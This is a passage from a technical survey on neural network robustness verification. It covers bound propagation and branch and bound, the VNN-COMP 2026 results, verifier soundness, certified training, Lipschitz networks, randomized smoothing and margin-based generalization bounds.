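Splitting the region at zero removes it. For x from −1 to 0, relu(x) is 0, so f is at least 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5. For x from 0 to 1, relu(−x) is 0 and the minimum is again 0.5. The two halves cover the whole region, so the prediction is robust.

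Linear bound propagation gets the same answer here without splitting. It keeps x as a symbol, much as Ranzato and Zanella's method does for SVMs, and replaces each undecided unit with two straight lines. Between l and u, relu(z) never rises above the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the endpoints of its graph. It also never falls below αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Substituting gives

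f(x) ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5.

In a deep network, the program works backward from the output, substituting such lines layer by layer until it has a linear function of the input that never exceeds the true output. The dual-norm formula for linear classifiers then gives the minimum of that function over the region. This method is called CROWN, and a refinement, α-CROWN, optimizes the slopes α to tighten the bound.

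Even the best slopes can fail. Let g(x) = 0.6 + relu(2x) − relu(x + 0.5), again for x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. The upper line for relu(x + 0.5) is 0.75(x + 1), and the lower line for relu(2x) is 2αx. The best slope is α = 0.375, which cancels x and leaves a bound of −0.15. The verifier now has to split, and it can do so on whether the unit relu(x + 0.5) is on:

- If the unit is off, g(x) = 0.6 + relu(2x), which is at least 0.6.
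- If the unit is on, g(x) = 0.1 + relu(2x) − x. Choosing α = 0.5 gives relu(2x) ≥ x, so g is at least 0.1.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier bounds the whole region and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it picks an undecided unit, creates one case where the unit is on and one where it is off, and bounds each case. It discards the cases it has proved and keeps splitting the rest, while an attack searches for a counterexample. A case with no undecided units left is an ordinary linear program, so the verifier is complete for ReLU networks if it solves these linear programs exactly. The number of cases can still double with each round of splitting.

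The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way and bounds many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Its β part includes each split's condition in the bound calculation.

### Why the tree shortcut fails

Trees divide the input space into boxes, but a network unit switches on where a weighted sum of all the inputs crosses zero, and that boundary can lie at any angle. The regions where the network is linear are therefore general polytopes, shapes whose flat faces can point in any direction.

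Chen and colleagues' method for trees relied on the lemma that if every two boxes in a set overlap, then all of them share a point. Polytopes lack this property. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and three units that are on when x > 0, when y > 0 and when x + y < −1. The first and second units are both on at (1, 1), the first and third at (1, −3), and the second and third at (−3, 1). But the three units can't all be on at once, because two positive numbers can't add up to less than −1.

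A verifier that checked only pairs would miss this conflict. For convex regions in d dimensions, Helly's theorem guarantees a common point only if every group of d + 1 regions shares one. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the verifier would have to check groups of 785. Intersecting polytopes is also harder than intersecting boxes. The overlap of two boxes is another box, which takes two numbers per feature to describe, while the overlap of two polytopes can have more faces than either.

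Having few input features also helps less when verifying networks than when verifying tree ensembles. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues give a bound of (2Kn)ᵈ steps, which is polynomial in K and n when d is fixed. For a ReLU network, the time is polynomial only if the number of layers is fixed as well.

Froese and colleagues reach that result by listing the linear regions. With d inputs and n units per hidden layer, the first hidden layer cuts the input space into at most about nᵈ regions. Within each of these, the second layer's inputs are linear functions of x, so its units cut the region into at most about nᵈ pieces, and so on. The verifier then solves linear programs for each final region. With two inputs and 100 units per layer, the upper bound is about 10,000 regions for one hidden layer and about 10²⁰ for five.

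When depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. Depth can make the number of linear pieces grow exponentially. For example, as x goes from 0 to 1, relu(2x) − relu(4x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Passing the result through an identical layer produces two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number of peaks. Twenty layers, with 40 units in total, create more than a million linear pieces. A tree ensemble can't produce this growth, because each comparison adds at most one breakpoint along its feature.

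Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing the regions is essentially the fastest possible method. This conclusion depends on the exponential-time hypothesis, but the NP-hardness results don't.

### What verifiers achieve in practice

The yearly verification competition best shows how far these methods get. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools competed on 3,373 questions in the main track. Each question consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property the outputs must have, and a time limit. The organisers ran all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost.

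A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got nothing for a question it left undecided. The organisers rescaled the totals on each of the 24 benchmarks so that the best tool got 100, which made 2,400 the highest possible score.

α,β-CROWN won with 2344.0. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2278.6, well ahead of PyRAT in third place with 1813.6. A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 questions and had no wrong answers.

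The competition also included a simple baseline, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then linear bound propagation without splitting. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total. That gap probably overstates how much splitting helps on typical properties, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed properties that plain CROWN could prove. The 94% also depends on the chosen problems and time limits, so a user can't treat it as the chance that verification will succeed on a new property.

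Progress is clear on ACAS Xu, an old benchmark of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 hidden units that can be on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. When Katz and colleagues first verified the networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them.

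The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are sets of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
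| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued units | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

α,β-CROWN proved every property of the network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third undecided for networks with fewer than 80,000. The size of the allowed change and the type of unit matter more than the number of parameters.

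If a unit's input is 2 at the original image and stays between 1.9 and 2.1 across the region, the unit is always on and adds no cases. If the region is larger and the input ranges from −0.3 to 4.3, the unit could be on or off, so it is undecided. Even a huge network is a linear classifier within a region where all its units are decided, so a single formula verifies it there. Some VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all of them to. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so the input can move in far fewer directions.

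A benchmark called ReluSplitter demonstrates this. Its program rewrites a network as a different one that computes the same function but has more undecided units. The rewritten network is harder to verify. The benchmark includes both original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 of its questions, while SuperSimple settled 43%.

Vision transformers are also difficult to verify because their self-attention layers multiply together quantities that both depend on the input and apply softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. Neither operation is piecewise linear, so on/off variables can't represent them exactly and the verifier has to bound curved functions. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly,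 and the properties allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255.

Exact verification takes a lot of computing even for networks trained to be easy to certify. For one 2026 benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, or 5%, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing. For one network the timeout rate was 14.3%, so the true share of images it classifies correctly and robustly could be from 60.3% to 74.6%.

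### Are the answers right?

A complete method can still give wrong answers when it runs on a real computer. One reason is that a verifier that relies on a general-purpose solver is subject to the solver's numerical errors. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in a footnote in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the verifier Marabou produced unsound results on vision transformers in 2024. For these networks, Marabou passed the final problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, which could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected.

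Rounding also makes it harder to say what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both be correct if one proved the original property and the other gave a counterexample to a slightly looser version. Under the 2026 rules the input must obey the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment.

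If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers don't penalize other tools for claiming a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the reference software rounds.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94, and nnenum gave 58. α,β-CROWN gave one, on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find.

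On most benchmarks, a false proof is harder to detect, because it is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, so few counterexamples remained to expose a mistake. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that transformers have become easy to verify.

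Some researchers account for rounding in their analysis. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool based on abstract interpretation, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the network can reach. Its developers designed that set to remain valid under floating-point rounding when the tool runs on a CPU, but they do not guarantee this on GPUs.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) goes further and treats the network as a computer program, with its actual floating-point operations. It tests eight general software verifiers on 912 examples written in C. The largest network has 170,000 parameters, far fewer than VGG-16.

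A verifier can also produce a proof that another program can check. In the triangle example, the constraints for having all three units on are x > 0, y > 0 and x + y < −1. Adding the first two gives x + y > 0, which contradicts the third. Farkas's lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees that any impossible set of linear constraints can be proved impossible this way, by multiplying the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them to get a contradiction.

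A proof for a whole branch-and-bound run can therefore consist of the list of splits and one set of multipliers for each final case. A short program can check the sums in exact arithmetic, so users don't have to trust the much larger verifier. These proofs can be long, because a search with a million final cases needs a million such sums.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues described a neural network verifier that produces proofs in 2022. The competition doesn't yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. For now, accepting a claim of robustness usually means trusting the tool.

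### How far this reaches towards language models

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes the main formal methods as still limited to small networks. It predicts that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible as abstract interpretation improves.

Memory is one obstacle. Standard bound-propagation programs keep all the weights and the coefficients of the bounding lines on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, spread them over several GPUs using techniques developed for training large models. The extra memory lets programs compute bounds for larger networks, but it does not tighten the bounds or reduce the number of cases to split.

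Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to specify what to prove. For image robustness, a natural choice is to cover every picture within a small ℓ∞ distance of the original, since these all look almost the same. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that text has no such convenient neighbourhood. Replacing "now" with "not" changes one letter but can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a good paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original.

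A claim about all texts up to a given length covers too many cases to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and observe its output must try every sequence in the worst case. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all strings that fit a fixed pattern, so the verifier can reason about the set as a whole.

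The desired behaviour needs a precise description too. Most network verifiers read properties written in a language called VNN-LIB, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) discusses its role. Version 1.0 expresses limits on a network's inputs and outputs. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can also relate several networks, or several runs of the same one. It is possible to write an inequality requiring that one token always score lower than another, but no one has found an inequality requiring that an answer be truthful or harmless.

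The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids part of this problem by verifying only a small final component. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list, for example to decide whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The designers generated variations of each sentence by altering characters, words or the whole phrasing, and took the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The verifier must prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

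α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 of these questions, finding 418 properties true and 662 false. However, a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence. The language model that produces the numbers remains unverified.

Another approach is to verify a small part of a transformer on a limited task. Interpretability researchers look for circuits, parts of a network that seem to carry out a particular behaviour, and usually support their explanations with examples and experiments. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) turns such explanations into claims that a solver can check over a finite set of inputs and a short list of candidate output tokens. For instance, the solver can test whether a connection in the circuit is necessary for the behaviour. The resulting proof covers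 every input in the set, but none outside it.

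## Can the margin certificate of a linear model be rebuilt in a deep network?

The distance formula for linear models has a counterpart for any network with a known Lipschitz constant, but for ordinary networks it gives certified radii close to zero. Researchers obtain useful radii by building networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, by training networks to be easier for a verifier to check, or by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. All three methods reduce accuracy, and the guarantee from voting holds only with high probability.

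### From score gap to certified radius

For a linear classifier, r* is the distance of the total from zero divided by the fastest rate at which the total can change. The same reasoning works for a network. Let g(x) be the gap between the top score and a rival's score, and let K be a Lipschitz constant of g. Moving the input by δ lowers the gap by at most K‖δ‖, so

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − K‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖ is less than g(x)/K, so the rival class can't outscore the predicted class within that distance. The smallest g(x)/K over all rivals is a certified radius.

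*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks designed for this certificate, uses a single constant L for the whole list of scores. Under Euclidean distance, the gap can change √2 times as fast as the list, because the top score can fall while the rival's rises by the same amount. The certified radius is therefore the gap divided by √2·L, or by 2L under ℓ∞. With scores of 3 and 1 and L = 1, the radius is 1.41 in Euclidean distance and 1 in ℓ∞.

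For a linear model the formula is exact, because the score changes at the same rate everywhere. A network may be steep in one region and flat in another, and K has to be large enough for the steepest part, even if that lies far from x, so the radius is only a lower bound on r*. With two classes and Euclidean distance, the radius equals r* if g changes at exactly rate 1 along the shortest path to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe networks, called signed distance classifiers, that are designed to come close to this.

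### Why ordinary networks get tiny radii

The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. If one layer at most doubles a distance and the next at most triples it, the two together stretch it by at most a factor of six. Under Euclidean distance, a layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1.

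Ten layers of norm 2 give a factor of L = 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With a gap of 5 between the top two scores, the certified radius is 5/(1.41 × 1,024), or about 0.0035. That is less than a change of one brightness level (1/255) in one colour value of one pixel. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help, because it also multiplies L by ten.

The product of the layer norms is often far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has norm 2, but together they leave positive inputs unchanged. Ten such layers in alternation have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of their norms is 1,024.

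A tighter estimate solves only part of the problem, because ordinary training doesn't discourage steep functions. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a certified Lipschitz bound of 140.6 for an ordinary MNIST network and 10.3 for one trained under a constraint. The constrained network was also slightly more accurate (97.8% versus 96.5%). If the two networks had equal gaps, the constrained network's radii would be almost 14 times as large, but its higher training loss suggests that its gaps are smaller.

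### Networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is. Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Merely shrinking the weights would also keep the constant below 1, but the layers would then shrink the differences between images and leave only small gaps between scores. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to obtain orthogonal weights:

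- Training can add a penalty that grows as the weights move away from orthogonality. The penalty competes with accuracy, so the weights end up only approximately orthogonal and the constant isn't guaranteed to be 1.
- The program can compute each weight matrix from free parameters, using a formula whose result is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, for example, the parameter could be an angle and the matrix a rotation by that angle.
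- The program can start with orthogonal matrices and move only along the set of such matrices, so that every update is itself a rotation.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the last approach to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. They compute the rotations with a fast approximation that introduces small errors, so they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

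Image networks normally use convolutions, which slide a small filter across the picture. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter acting on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture and possibly flips the sign of its values. They therefore dropped convolutions and instead shifted some channels by one pixel and mixed the channels with orthogonal matrices. They also replaced ReLU with a function that takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged, so it has no flat region.

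A network with a Lipschitz constant L of 1 can still give nearly equal scores to all classes, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. Training must therefore also widen the correct class's lead over the others. One common loss penalizes any image whose correct class leads by less than √2·L·ε, the gap required to certify radius ε. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, a standard Euclidean test radius of about 0.14, the required lead is 0.20.

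On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the largest LipNeXt model classifies 92.7% of unaltered test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues added synthetic images from a generative model to its training data. Without the synthetic images, their best certified accuracy at 36/255 was 73.2%.

ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. The two-billion-parameter version trained for a radius of 36/255 has 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. For a radius of 1, the figures are 41.0% and 22.4%. Larger networks do better. On a subset of 400 classes, making a 32-layer network four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

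This approach doesn't carry over directly to transformers. The products in their attention layers can have slopes that grow without limit, as the slope of x² does, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Restricting the inputs to a bounded range gives a finite constant, but it may be very large. Replacing the product with a negative squared distance also gives a finite constant, but it grows with the length of the input sequence. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

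### Certified training

Adversarial training alters each training image to try to fool the network, then teaches the network to classify the altered copy correctly. This makes networks harder to fool, but their robustness is difficult to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255. It withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.4% of test images. But when they ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it did not prove the network robust on any of them.

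Certified training instead makes a verifier's bound part of the training objective. In the basic version, the program does the following for each training image:

1. It takes the box of all inputs within ε of the image.
2. It uses interval arithmetic to compute a range for every class score.
3. It computes the loss as if the correct class had its lowest possible score and every other class its highest.
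4. It adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

The earlier example f(x) = 1.5 − relu(x) − relu(−x) shows the effect. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.5. If training reduces the weight on each relu from 1 to 0.7, the bound becomes 1.5 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.1, which proves that f is positive on this interval. The new function is flatter, so it may fit the data less well.

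Interval bounds work better for training than the linear bounds preferred for verification, even though the linear bounds are tighter. Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter bounds make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimize.

Interval training on its own costs a lot of accuracy, so current methods mix it with adversarial training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimizes

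α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack),

where α lies between 0 and 1. Melis and colleagues use a similar mixture, but replace the attack term with one that teaches the network to copy an adversarially trained model. In their tests, lowering α raised ordinary accuracy throughout. It raised certified accuracy too at first, but below a certain point certified accuracy fell sharply. The mixed loss is no longer an upper limit on the worst case. That doesn't undermine the certificates, because a sound verifier still checks the finished network.

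The table gives results for ℓ∞ changes. Kaulen trained the MTL-IBP networks for the 2026 verification competition, as Ladner and colleagues report. SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz network designed for ℓ∞ distance.

| Data and radius | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
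| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, wide network | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SortNet | 25.69% | 18.18% |

At a radius of 8/255, SortNet leads by more than four percentage points. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" in that setting. These methods are well behind at the smaller radii.

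Progress at 8/255 has been slow. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, a well-tuned version of plain interval training already reaches 35.28%, so the newer ReLU-network methods in the table add about half a point at most. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, earlier papers overstated the gains because they usually compared a single setting per method, although each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods systematically and compared the whole range of trade-offs, recent advances looked much smaller, especially at larger radii, and no single method was best throughout.

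Certified training makes robustness provable but lowers ordinary accuracy, compared with the adversarially trained networks that Melis and colleagues used as teachers. For perturbations of up to 2/255, it lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.7% to 79.2%. The share of images that withstood attack fell only from 72.4% to 68.4%, while certified accuracy rose from about zero to 65.1%. The true share of images on which the certified network is robust is therefore between 65.1% and 68.4%. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy fell by almost 20 points, from 73.6% to 53.7%.

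### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any network design. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value, and predicts the class the network outputs most often. The certificate applies to this procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the network itself.

Let p be the probability that the network predicts the top class on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p exceeds one half, the smoothed prediction can't change within a Euclidean distance of

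R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.64. A version that also uses the runner-up's probability q gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which increases the result to 0.76 if q is 0.04.

R is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Averaging over noise smooths out abrupt changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ whatever the underlying network. Φ⁻¹(p) is zero when p is one half, so it acts as the margin, and dividing it by 1/σ gives R. For a linear classifier, R is the exact distance to the boundary. If x lies at distance d, the noise leaves it on the same side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), so R = σ × d/σ = d.

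Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it by sampling. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies and a 99.9% confidence level. The program counts how many copies the network assigns to the top class, calculates a lower limit for p at that confidence level, and puts the limit into the formula. If the network assigns 9,000 of the 10,000 copies to the top class, the lower limit is about 0.89 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.61. With 90 copies out of 100, the radius would be about 0.38.

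Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is only 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ. Doubling that cap would take nearly 90 billion copies.

Users must therefore choose σ with a radius in mind. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of σ on CIFAR-10 with an existing smoothed classifier. With σ = 0.25, it classified 86.6% of images correctly but certified none at radius 1. With σ = 1, it certified 19.3% at that radius, but its accuracy dropped to 48.0%.

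One randomized smoothing method picks the noise level σ for each image. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. The final certified radius is the smaller of this radius and the main classifier's. After fine-tuning, the combined system had 70.5% accuracy and certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5. It took 22.6 seconds per image on a single GPU, compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing. A 1-Lipschitz network needs only one forward pass to produce its certificate.

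### Denoisers

Most networks perform badly on noisy images, so p is low and the radius is small. One remedy is to train the network on noisy images, and another is to put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The formula still holds with a denoiser, because the denoiser and classifier together count as a single network.

The best current denoisers are diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise. They normally remove it in many small steps, but here they estimate the noise once and subtract it, because many steps would be slow and let errors build up. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that errors in this estimate produce pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for noise that causes especially damaging errors and trained the classifier on the resulting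 pictures.

On ImageNet this raised certified accuracy at radius 1 to 64%, from 59% for a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images. Each figure is based on only 100 test images, so its margin of error is nine or ten percentage points, and the difference may be due to chance.

The table compares recent results in Euclidean distance. None of these figures is directly comparable with the ℓ∞ results above.

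| Method | Data | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14; 68.6% at 0.28; 55.8% at 0.42 |
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 69.6% at 0.25; 62.8% at 0.5; 46.6% at 1 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |
| Smoothing, Sun and colleagues | ImageNet | 74.0% | 60.6% at 0.5; 48.0% at 1 |
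| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | 79% | 74% at 0.5; 64% at 1; 56% at 1.5 |

Smoothing has a large lead on ImageNet, partly because it can use big pretrained transformers, which the other two methods can't yet certify at that scale. But smoothing still lowers accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports an ordinary ImageNet accuracy of 88.6% for BEiT, a large transformer. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, a smoothed BEiT classifier reached 74.4% with σ = 0.5 and 56.0% with σ = 1.

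### Limits in high dimension

As with linear models, converting a Euclidean radius to an ℓ∞ radius divides it by √d for inputs with d values. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so a Euclidean radius of 108/255 covers a change of only 1.95/255 in every value. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at that Euclidean radius therefore also holds at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255, but it is well below MTL-IBP's 66.04% at 2/255. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 2/255, about 0.008.

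The conversion gives weaker guarantees for larger images. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, so a Euclidean radius of 1 covers a change of only 0.66/255 in each. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would take a Euclidean radius of about 12. With 10,000 samples, the radius can be at most 3.2σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.8. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would hide the picture.

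Changing the type of noise doesn't remove this limit. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in 2020 that for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. The formula for the Euclidean radius doesn't contain d, and larger pictures can tolerate more noise per pixel because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Smoothing therefore remains useful on ImageNet for Euclidean changes, but certified training or a network like SortNet is better for ℓ∞ changes.

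### Is a small distance the right thing to certify?

One objection is that users rarely care about tiny changes to pixel values. They want a classifier to cope with fog, a new camera angle or a sticker on a road sign, which can each change many pixels by far more than 8/255. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure. They warn that users may expect more from "guaranteed" robustness than the certificates provide, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

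Attackers needn't stay within the certified distance either. Suppose a system receives a picture that someone may have altered, and certifies its label within radius r. If the alteration was no larger than r, the system would have given the original picture the same label. But the system can't measure the alteration, so it can't use the certificate to detect an attack.

A partial reply is that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. If changing each pixel by 2/255 can flip a label, the classifier is unreliable even when the scene stays the same. Failing the test is therefore informative, but passing it is only weak evidence that the classifier can handle fog or stickers.

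The objection is weaker where small numerical errors are the main concern. One set of networks in the 2026 verification competition estimates the remaining life of a mechanical component in an aircraft from sensor readings. The properties to be verified allow between 2 and 16 of the input values to vary by 5% to 40%. A separate range for each reading describes sensor error reasonably well, and these ranges are much larger than the changes researchers certify for photographs.

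Researchers can also certify more realistic changes by describing them in terms of their cause. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an object classifier's output stays the same as a camera moves forward or turns. Its designers used a detailed 3D scan of each room to find the range of values that each pixel takes during the movement. The movements are minute, for example a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Each movement depends on one number, but the benchmark gives every pixel an independent range, so the verifier must also cover a vast number of images that no camera position could produce.

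## What do margin bounds promise for SVMs and boosted trees?

A large margin also limits a classifier's average error on new data. If a linear classifier separates n training examples with margin γ, the bound on its error is roughly proportional to 1/(γ²n), regardless of the number of features. Similar bounds hold for boosted trees and random forests. Researchers now know these rates almost exactly, but the bounds are useful only when the margin or the training set is large.

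### Why limited capacity prevents overfitting

Suppose a classifier is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new data. The chance that it makes no mistakes on n independent training examples is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). So if someone picked the classifier before seeing the data, a perfect training score is strong evidence that it is accurate.

Training picks the classifier after seeing the data, and with enough candidates, a bad one may fit by luck. With N candidates and n training examples, the chance that any candidate with error above ε fits the data perfectly is at most N·e^(−εn). Setting this bound equal to δ gives ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n. With a million candidates, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.00017. So with at least 95% probability, every candidate that fits the training data perfectly has an error of at most 0.017%.

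This is an example of uniform convergence, which means training error is close to error on new data for every classifier in the class at once. A class that can fit any labels gets no such guarantee, which is the difficulty with large neural networks.

There are infinitely many halfspaces, so N is infinite. On a finite set of points, however, many halfspaces assign the same labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane can produce all eight labelings of three points that don't lie on one line, but no set of four points can be labeled in all sixteen ways. If the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Lines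 in the plane therefore have VC dimension 3, and halfspaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1.

By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v produces at most (eN/v)^v labelings of N points. Halfspaces on 784-pixel images have VC dimension 785, so they produce at most about 10^2,230 of the 10^60,206 possible labelings of 200,000 images.

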